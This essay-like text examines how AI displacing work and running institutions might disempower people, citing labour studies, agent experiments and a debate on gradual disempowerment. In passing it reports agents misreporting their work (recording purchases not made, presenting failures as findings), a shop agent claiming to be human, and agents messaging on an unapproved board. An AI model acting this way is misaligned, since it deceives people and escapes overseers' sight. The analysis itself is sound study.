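Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI, because the work stays local but machines do it. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, compared 741 American labour markets from 2005 to 2016. They used a similar method, but with the spread of robots in European industries in place of Chinese exports to other countries. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, the income gap between men and women narrowed by 4.2 per cent. Divorces rose by 9 per cent and the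 number of couples living together unmarried by 10 per cent. Marriages fell by only 1 per cent, which could be chance. Births within marriage fell by 12 per cent and births outside it rose by 15 per cent, leaving the overall birth rate unchanged.

Both studies found that men's losses weaken marriage, but their other findings differ. Trade reduced births and slightly reduced unmarried cohabitation, whereas robots increased cohabitation and did not change total births. Anelli and colleagues also point out that robots created service jobs in some places, and that many of these jobs suited women. An AI system that could also do those jobs might have quite different effects.

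Restoring men's wages might not restore marriage. Anelli and colleagues describe research finding that the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s raised marriage rates, while the more recent fracking boom raised births but did not change marriage rates. Customs may have changed in between, so that well-paid men no longer expected to marry before having children. A generous basic income could also fail to raise marriage rates.

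### Money without work

Retirement is the most common case in which people stop working but keep an income, so it can help show whether lost wages cause the harm. Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies that measured Jahoda's functions, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The table shows how many standard deviations unemployed and retired people fall below employed people on each item. The last column shows how much better a person's mental health tends to be when they have one standard deviation more of that item and the other items stay the same.

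| What a job supplies | Shortfall if unemployed | Shortfall if retired | Weight for mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.73 | None reported | 0.20 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | None reported | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Multiplying each shortfall by its weight and adding the results gives a rough prediction that unemployed people's mental health would be about 0.46 standard deviations worse than that of employed people. Paul and colleagues don't make this prediction. Lost income accounts for just under a third of the gap and lost status for about a quarter. Lost activity accounts for 3 per cent, which is surprising given how the men of Marienthal spent their days. For retired people, the predicted gap is only about 0.19 standard deviations, and nearly half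 of it comes from the loss of shared purpose.

On these figures, replacing people's wages would help a lot but leave most of the harm in place. But the weights come from correlations and may exaggerate what work contributes, because depression can make someone feel useless and stop seeing friends. The six items together explain only 19 per cent of the variation in mental health. Retired people are also older, and some see fewer people because they are ill or widowed.

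Students and homemakers do better than retired people. Students score only 0.18 standard deviations below employed people on the five latent functions combined, and homemakers don't differ significantly from employed people. Paul and colleagues suspect that both groups do well partly because of employment, which would make these results less encouraging for a world without jobs. School prepares people for jobs and resembles one, and many homemakers are on leave from jobs they can return to. This explanation may be right for homemakers, but a university could keep its timetable even if no degree led to a job. Students might be less likely to attend, though.

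Lottery winners who stop work differ from people whose jobs disappear, because they choose to stop and can usually go back. They might still seem a better comparison than pensioners, since luck decides who wins. People who receive a basic income also choose whether to work, and their friends are still at work during the day.

### If everyone stopped at once

The loss of status would probably shrink if nobody had a job. Retired people don't do paid work either, but they lack status far less than the unemployed do, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job. If nobody were expected to work, a man of 35 could say he had no job without embarrassment. He might still want something to be proud of, and people might find other ways to rank one another.

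In Marienthal nearly everybody lost work together. Jahoda and colleagues thought the shared misfortune was one reason quarrels between the political parties became milder. But personal spite increased. Anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while claiming relief rose from 9 in 1928 and 1929 to 28 in the next two years, and 21 of the later accusations were unfounded. The men's days also lost their structure even though their neighbours had nothing to do either. Sharing the loss did little to prevent this, at least among people who were poor and knew that much of Austria was still at work.

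Marriage is harder to predict. In the trade study, a one-unit loss shared equally between men's and women's jobs would lower the share of young women who are married by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 if it fell only on men. But women's losses probably raised marriage rates because a husband with a wage became more valuable, and that can't happen if no husband has a wage. Becker's theory implies that an equal basic income for everyone would weaken the economic case for marrying, since neither spouse would be the higher earner, though this might not affect couples who marry for love.

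### Whether AI has begun to remove jobs

So far, AI has not caused job losses on anything like this scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month up to June 2026. They grouped occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment in the firms studied grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the occupations with the most such tasks grew by about 4 per cent.

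The picture is worse for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81,$$

so young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. The same measure gave 15 per cent a year earlier, and older workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers do their own. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

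Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data, and it shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. In January 2026, Iscenko and Millet called an earlier version of the diagnosis flawed.

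The main rival explanation is remote work. Jobs that AI can do tend to be jobs that people can do from home, and managers may hesitate to hire beginners they will rarely meet. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The economist Joshua Mask likewise finds lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

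The timing also suggests that remote work was the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026. They add that exposed occupations had only fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and have since dropped below it.

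Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate routine tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI. It is fairly clear that young people are having more trouble getting into certain desk jobs, but not yet clear how much of this is due to AI.

A hiring slowdown also affects people differently from a factory closure. Some young people never get colleagues or a daily routine in the first place, like the woman in the imagined town who trained as a teacher. The marriage studies may be a poor guide to the effects, because they mainly concern men who lost manual work, whereas women are on average more exposed to AI than men. After the earlier job losses, many young women enrolled in education, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute best for the kind of knowledge taught there.

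## Whether artificial agents can run institutions without people

A company that hires fewer beginners still has people in charge who could start hiring again. Scenarios of complete displacement assume that institutions can eventually manage without those people too, which is a bigger step than replacing any one worker. When the imagined town's school brought in its first AI tutor, the remaining teachers could notice and make up for its mistakes. Once the last teacher has left, other agents have to do this.

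To take over a whole institution, agents would have to hold roles, so that parents, for example, know what to expect from a tutor. They would have to follow rules, revise the ones that stop working, and settle disputes even when the loser does not want to comply. The institution would also have to survive power cuts, fraud and the replacement of one model by the next. Hanson's copied minds could presumably do all this, since they would be copies of people who already can, but nobody has made one, so the evidence has to come from language models.

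Kulveit and colleagues' argument can hold even if people still work in institutions, stacking shelves or signing rulings, as long as little depends on what they decide. But if someone has to step in every week to prevent a disaster, the institution still depends on her, and she keeps the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

### Conventions nobody designed

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models can establish a convention that nobody gave them. (*Science Advances* published the paper in 2025.) A convention is an arbitrary pattern that a group shares, such as shaking hands. The researchers used the "naming game", which works as follows:

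1. The researchers set up 24 agents, all running the same language model, each with an empty memory.
2. A program picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in a random order.
3. Each agent chooses one letter as its "name" for that turn.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose the same number.
5. Each agent's memory records both letters, the result and its score, but keeps only its last five turns.
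6. The program picks another pair, and the game continues.

Ashery and colleagues didn't tell the agents that they belonged to a group, and rewarded them only for agreeing within pairs. Even so, the whole population settled on one letter with all four models they tried, and did so within fifteen rounds with three of them. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, at about the same speed.

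A simpler version with only two letters helps explain this. In one set of tests, agents that matched their first partner kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and agents that failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. A letter that happens to be slightly more common therefore produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still.

Luck only partly determined which letter won. Groups favoured particular letters even when single agents showed no preference at the start. The preference appeared by an agent's third turn, because the models responded unevenly to memories that mixed successes and failures. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed the group's choice, which supports Critch's view that making each system safe may not be enough.

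Once a group settled on a letter, it kept that letter indefinitely. The researchers could change the group's choice only by adding enough agents that always chose the alternative.

This is real coordination, but the easiest kind. Nobody is worse off if a group settles on M rather than Q, so the agents had no conflicting interests. Farmers who share a river have a much harder problem, because a rule that suits those upstream may ruin those downstream. The researchers' program also chose the pairs, kept the score and maintained the agents' memories. The researchers instructed each model to predict a player's next move, so the models were arguably forecasting moves rather than choosing their own.

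### How much of Moltbook was autonomous

Moltbook, a forum reserved for AI agents, seemed to show much more than this when it opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, published manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of this the agents had done unprompted. The software behind them wakes each agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so human involvement should make the gaps between its posts irregular. Li measured the irregularity with the coefficient of variation,

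$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3.

Over fourteen days, 9,838 agents posted at least five times. Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1.0 as under human influence, with the rest in between. Li examined six phenomena that had attracted attention outside the forum and could trace none to a clearly autonomous agent.

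Timing is an imperfect guide to whether a person is involved. An agent might post irregularly without human intervention because its instructions sometimes gave it nothing to respond to. A person could also write propaganda and schedule it to go out every four hours. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in the text of the posts, and they did not match the timing at all. Li takes this to mean that the two methods measure different things, but one of them may be a poor measure of human involvement.

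A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook after a security failure provided better evidence, because no agent could return until somebody logged it in again. Agents that posted irregularly made up 87.7 per cent of those active in the first six hours after the restart, far above their usual share, as one would expect if they had attentive owners. About three-quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown never reappeared during the study.

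Even an agent that nobody prompts follows a person's directions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some owners leave it more latitude than others. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which draws on interviews with owners, quotes one agent's reply about this arrangement: "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". However, the agent's owner had influenced how it would answer such questions. Some of the accounts may not have belonged to AI systems, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether they did.

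The agents also engaged little with one another, which makes it hard to run a court or even a small club. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a study by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues that found only 4.1 per cent reciprocity on the forum and classed 88.8 per cent of comments as shallow.

Owners had signed their agents up to talk on Moltbook. But in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents being tested had exchanged over 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had approved.

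### A market of agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals with a budget of $100 each, and nobody could intervene once trading began. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

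For research, the company also ran three extra versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Across the runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. But people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

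Agents can find trading partners and agree on prices without a fixed procedure. A market also needs ways to deal with sellers who don't deliver and buyers who don't pay. The agents in this market had little of that to do, because Anthropic had promised that the deals would go ahead and the traders were colleagues who would see each other at work. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

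### Shops run by agents

In an earlier experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius had to deal with adversaries because its customers were employees who enjoyed tricking it. In the first trial, which lasted about a month, Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

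For the second phase, the company used newer models and better software for tracking stock and customers. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. The company also gave Claudius a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

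Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. Shared blind spots are a serious problem for any institution made of agents. An appeal court, for example, is useful partly because its judges differ from the judge below. If all the judges are copies of one model, the appeal may only repeat the error. Agents built on different models might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

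Procedures helped more than the manager did. When the researchers made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, its offers became more realistic. Claudius could follow rules, but people had noticed the problem and written the rules.

Claudius was much worse at establishing who held which office. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, Claudius accepted an employee's claim, made without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. After more mischief, it announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. These people also stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything.

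Andon Labs has since put newer agents in charge of larger businesses. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, claims that these businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He guesses that AI will be able to replace people completely at a company like Walmart in about two years, and in health care in five. He has an obvious interest in such forecasts, though he also says that agents do better when the business is simpler. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested one of his agents by giving it many orders at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the goods were due, and they arrived just in time.

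At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna sets prices, chooses the stock and schedules the staff. It also found the painters and interviewed applicants by phone. People remain responsible for more than Petersson's description suggests. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, Andon Labs signed the lease, provided $100,000 and legally employs the workers. If Luna cancels someone's shift, people at the company sort out the pay.

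Luna, the AI store manager, later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder. Human managers also forget policies, but they usually have colleagues who can remind them.

Neither of the company's larger businesses has yet shown that it can cover its costs. The market had lost about $13,000 by the time of the Bloomberg report, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September account of a shop with no customers. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona manages a café where human baristas make the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café has made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April and has less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Many cafés lose money in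 their first months, so these figures are weak evidence that agents are bad managers, but for now the businesses stay open because the company pays for them.

### Agents doing research

The most impressive claim about agents in a human organisation comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using ratings from its own models.

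In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with less supervision. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in model credits and computing power for experiments to answer them. The researchers who had written those papers graded the agents' results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

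The agents did all the engineering without help. They failed mainly at judging what their results were worth. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credits unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and barely changed the direction of their research. An institution made up of such agents might repeat its mistakes even if it had excellent procedures for reporting them.

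Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who had already argued that AI will change society slowly. But on one of the questions, a second model running on different software failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

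The study doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. Laboratory staff who choose the questions and throw out bad answers could give agents a large share of the work long before the agents could run the laboratory.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on a government website, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. In a speech during the parliamentary session on the new government, the avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

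According to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, Rama has said that the government uses Diella to process data quickly and does not delegate final decisions to it. In MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister describes the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. In 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*, Diella presents a procurement reform by video message, which is closer to a spokesman's job. Albania has given software the title while people do the work, the reverse of the arrangement in the imagined town's court.

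Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the AI minister, made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Digi24 reports that prosecutors later put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest in a corruption case that includes accusations of rigging tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) notes the irony that Rama had promised Diella would end corruption in tenders. DW quotes the communications professor Artan Fuga, who considers the appointment a distraction that had the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. The case so far offers little evidence that an AI system can hold public office, though it suggests that a government can find it useful to claim that one does.

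### What would demonstrate a self-sustaining institution

Agents have coordinated to agree on shared names, trade snowboards and divide up the work of a shop. To sustain itself, an institution must also replace its members, change its rules, resolve disputes and pay its bills without outside help. In every group of agents described here, people supplied the money, set the goals or dealt with emergencies.

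To test for the second, researchers could give several hundred agents, whose interests really conflicted, a pool of computing power to earn and share. The agents would run the pool for a few years while the researchers logged every human intervention. During that time, the researchers could replace each model with one from another company to see whether its role continued. They could double the price of electricity, so that an old sharing rule became ruinous, and add an agent that cheats. They could also disconnect everything for two days, as happened to Moltbook, but leave the agents to restart themselves. A second set of groups would have human help throughout. If the groups without help did just as well, people would no longer be necessary to that institution, though it would still be simpler than a court.

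The standard shouldn't be perfection. Governments rescue banks, and parents lend money to their children's cafés. A useful measure is how often agents need a rescue compared with people doing the same work. Suppose emergencies arrive at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average, and any one of them would finish the institution if nobody came. Its chance of lasting $t$ years alone is

$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

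A shop that needs one rescue a month has $\lambda = 12$ and about a six-in-a-million chance of lasting a year by itself. To have an even chance of lasting ten years, it must need rescue only about once every fourteen years. An agent could therefore become very good at the daily work while its shop remained far from independent.

Those rare emergencies would also be the hardest for people to handle. Someone whose job is to rescue the shop once in fourteen years may not know where the keys are and may never have seen the shop go wrong.

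## Whether institutions would still serve people they do not need

If agents could run the town's clinic, court and tax office for decades without people having to step in, residents would still have their votes and savings, but no one would need their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect the services would drift away from what residents want. The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in what he describes as very rough notes on their paper, argues that people, or at least some people, could lose their jobs without losing their influence. Kulveit and several others then debated this with him.

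### Who gets the money when wages stop

Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that the income would then go to the humans who own the machines, chips and land. These owners needn't understand the new economy, because AI systems could invest for them, much as venture capital funds invest other people's money now. The AI systems might earn nothing. If they did earn, copying would push their pay down to the cost of running them, as it does for Hanson's ems, and they would have nothing left to save. If they grew rich anyway, governments could tax their income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

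None of this would reassure the woman who trained as a teacher unless she owns shares. Davidson expects a small fraction of people to own the capital and thinks economic power would become very concentrated. He argues only that humans would still hold that power.

One of Kulveit's defenders thought the reasoning about AI pay would also imply, wrongly, that companies in competitive markets can't grow enormous. They too spend most of what they earn, yet some do. Davidson conceded that AI pay would probably stay a little above running costs, so his argument depends more on the tax than it first seems to.

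Kulveit's main reply is that shares and taxes are worth something only while a state enforces them. Davidson answered that this is already true. The defender pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because although people already depend on the state to protect their property, they would have much more to lose if it stopped once they could no longer earn a living.

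Ownership can also come to exist in name only. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the proceeds, but he no longer has either power. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. The monarchy is therefore a poor model of gradual loss, but it still shows that money collected in someone's name may not be his to spend.

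### How a small gap grows

The following figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose AI systems control 1 per cent of all wealth, people control the rest, and AI-controlled wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster. With continuous compounding, the AI share $s$ after $t$ years satisfies

$$\frac{s(t)}{1-s(t)} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,e^{0.05t}.$$

An observer would notice hardly any change in the first few decades. The share is about 11 per cent after 50 years, passes one half in about year 92, and reaches about 60 per cent after 100 years.

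Davidson could fairly ask where the gap comes from, because AI systems would manage people's wealth too. It might arise because people spend part of their returns on living expenses, while AI systems could reinvest nearly everything. People might also miss some opportunities by insisting on checking what their AI managers do.

Now suppose a government takes 5 per cent of AI-controlled wealth each year. Both kinds of wealth then grow at the same rate, and the AI share stays at 1 per cent for as long as the tax lasts. (A slightly lower rate is enough if the government gives the proceeds to people.) If AI-controlled wealth would otherwise have grown by 10 per cent a year, the tax takes half of its returns, which is close to Davidson's figure. But if the government ends the tax after fifty years, the AI share rises to 60 per cent over the next century. Davidson is right that a tax can stop the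 process, so the dispute is over who could keep levying it.

Some governments might struggle from the start to tax the profit from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, with one that imports it, such as the United Kingdom. In the importing country, the profit goes abroad as a licence fee, so even a British parliament loyal to its voters could struggle to collect it.

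Companies can also shift profits and patents abroad. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites Faivre and Cen, who therefore prefer taxes on AI activity or excess profits to ordinary corporate tax. It also cites the legal scholar Oberson, who argues that a tax bill must go to an identifiable person or legal entity, not to an AI system. If some AI systems come to own themselves in practice, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, tax authorities might have no one to bill.

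One popular proposal is a token tax, which charges for AI use by the amount of text or other data a model processes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that the tax would eventually raise very little, because AI services would make up a shrinking share of output as hardware or human inputs became the bottleneck. Nearly all income would go to capital, so governments would have to tax capital. At a rate close to 100 per cent, everybody would share the income from capital even if only a few people still owned it.

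*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that a basic income must rise in line with capital income, or its recipients fall further behind. The few who own the capital would therefore gain by lobbying for a slower rise, which sounds much more reasonable than abolishing the payment. If the economy grew by 7 per cent a year and the basic income by 2, recipients would get richer every year, but after fifty years their share of total income would be less than a tenth of what it had been.

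Davidson sketches a scheme to avoid an annual fight over payments, in which the government would use AI taxes to give everyone some money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Economists call a similar idea universal basic capital. People would own a stake instead of waiting for a payment, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* speculates that this would give existing owners less reason to cheat. The scheme would still need courts to protect small shareholders from large ones.

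*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, makes a general case for optimism, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes may do less harm to AI systems than to people, since a heavily taxed person may work less, while an AI system may have no notion of leisure. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the government continuing to do what voters ask.

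### What customers can control

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but if people have the money, they will decide what sells. He admits that some products would exploit their buyers, as he thinks some apps do already. But he expects that those buyers will visibly do worse and lose status, and that other people will copy those who are flourishing.

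Kulveit replies that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He points to people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous social media accounts for small payments and influence right-wing discussion in the United States. They have almost no money, yet they affect what much richer people think. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. A defender of the paper replies that these owners would mostly be shareholders in companies competing for attention, and that people already make clickbait for a living.

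Another participant said the French court read Voltaire, who mocked people like them, because he was much wittier than anyone who wrote on the aristocrats' behalf. If AI makes wit easy to produce, people need not turn to their critics for it. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might produce material in favour of human control that is about as entertaining as everybody else's, and people may prefer it because it is on their side.

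Customers are good at punishing a company that sells them something they recognise as bad, but much worse at it when the product changes what they want. Smokers, for example, had plenty of money they could have spent elsewhere, but they kept buying cigarettes for decades.

### What oil has done to governments

Oil-rich states give some idea of how a government behaves when it doesn't depend on its citizens for money. In a rentier state, a few people produce most of the government's income and everyone else helps to spend it. Political scientists have suggested several reasons why such a state might be less democratic. People who pay little tax may see less reason to demand a say in government. The government can also buy off critics with jobs and subsidies, discourage independent groups from forming, and pay for a large security force.

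Ross (2001) tested these ideas in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. Oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, after he allowed for income, religion, past government and other factors. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, since farming employs many people and oil fields employ very few.

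The evidence on why oil has this effect is thinner. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but this explained only a little of the difference.

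A more serious problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways nobody has measured. For example, a weak government might leave a country both undemocratic and without any industry besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) supported this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* with data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined individually had become more democratic over time.

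Andersen and Ross (*The Big Oil Change*, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Most of those two centuries therefore reveal little about governments with oil money. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as fast. The 53 states had become more democratic, but more slowly than countries without oil.

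This is a fairly convincing reply, because the effect appears about when the theory predicts, once governments themselves receive the money. It also holds when Andersen and Ross compare countries with their own past. But Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and the decades since 1980 include the fall of communism, which brought democracy to a number of countries that happened to have little oil. Latin America also doesn't fit the pattern. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

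Norway is the hardest case for the view that such income corrupts governments. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its economy, which put it between Syria and Iran on Ross's list of the countries most reliant on oil. He found no discernible damage to democracy there, or in Britain and the United States. In his model, an oil find worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

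Optimists can reasonably conclude from Norway's oil wealth that a rich country with strong institutions can share a windfall. But the Norwegian government still needs its people, most of whom work and pay tax on their wages. Oil revenue supplements those taxes. Full automation would eliminate the wages, and no country has ever governed a population whose contributions it did not need.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so the timing of any safeguard probably matters. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies this lesson to AI and urges governments to pass token taxes while they still have an incentive to look after their people. It weakens its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have generally had comfortable lives and little say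 in government, which resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

### Soldiers, workers and pensioners

People may also have gained rights by being useful to the state in other ways. Besides Tilly's history of Europe, Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. A country with automated factories and an automated army would have less reason to make those investments.

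Historically, the link between a state needing people and serving them has been loose. Many dictators have conscripted millions of men and given them little in return. Pensioners do not fight and mostly do not work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. The vote can evidently protect people whose labour the state no longer needs.

It is less clear that this protection could extend to everyone at once. Pensioners have working children who would be angry if their parents went hungry, and today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves. If the state didn't need any of its voters, they would have no allies whom it did need. Still, pensioners are evidence that rights can outlast the bargain that produced them, perhaps for a long time.

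*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, combines these worries with the comparison to oil. Drago and Laine apply the argument about tax revenue to companies as well as governments, since both invest in people partly for the financial return. Among other remedies, they want ordinary people to have capable AI so that they keep some economic power.

The comparison with oil may understate the danger, because AI, unlike oil, can do the other jobs in the country. It may also overstate the danger, because many of the worst-affected oil states had weak institutions when the money arrived, while several of the leading AI companies are in a long-established democracy. It is hard to tell which difference matters more, and a regression on oil exports can't settle the question.

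### A few people in charge, or nobody

Writers often conflate two outcomes. Most people could lose their influence to a small number of owners, executives and officials, or those few could lose theirs as well, so that no human directed anything important. Every rentier state has rulers who remain in charge, and oil revenues strengthened them against their citizens. All of this evidence, including what Drago and Laine cite, therefore supports a concentration of power much better than a loss of power by everyone.

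Anyone who predicts the universal version has to explain how the people at the top lose control. Davidson finds this hard to imagine if AI systems are aligned. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies would have truthful and extremely capable advisers. They could ask whether their policies were about to make them irrelevant, and change course if so.

Kulveit thinks this is wrong about how powerful people live. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of her time serving the institution she nominally directs, and the institution's AI systems would serve it too. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as a whole, he argues, the humans in office may end up approving whatever it proposes, as the judge approves the court's drafts. If it is loyal to the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming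 and adjust the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared aims, which usually include protecting its people.

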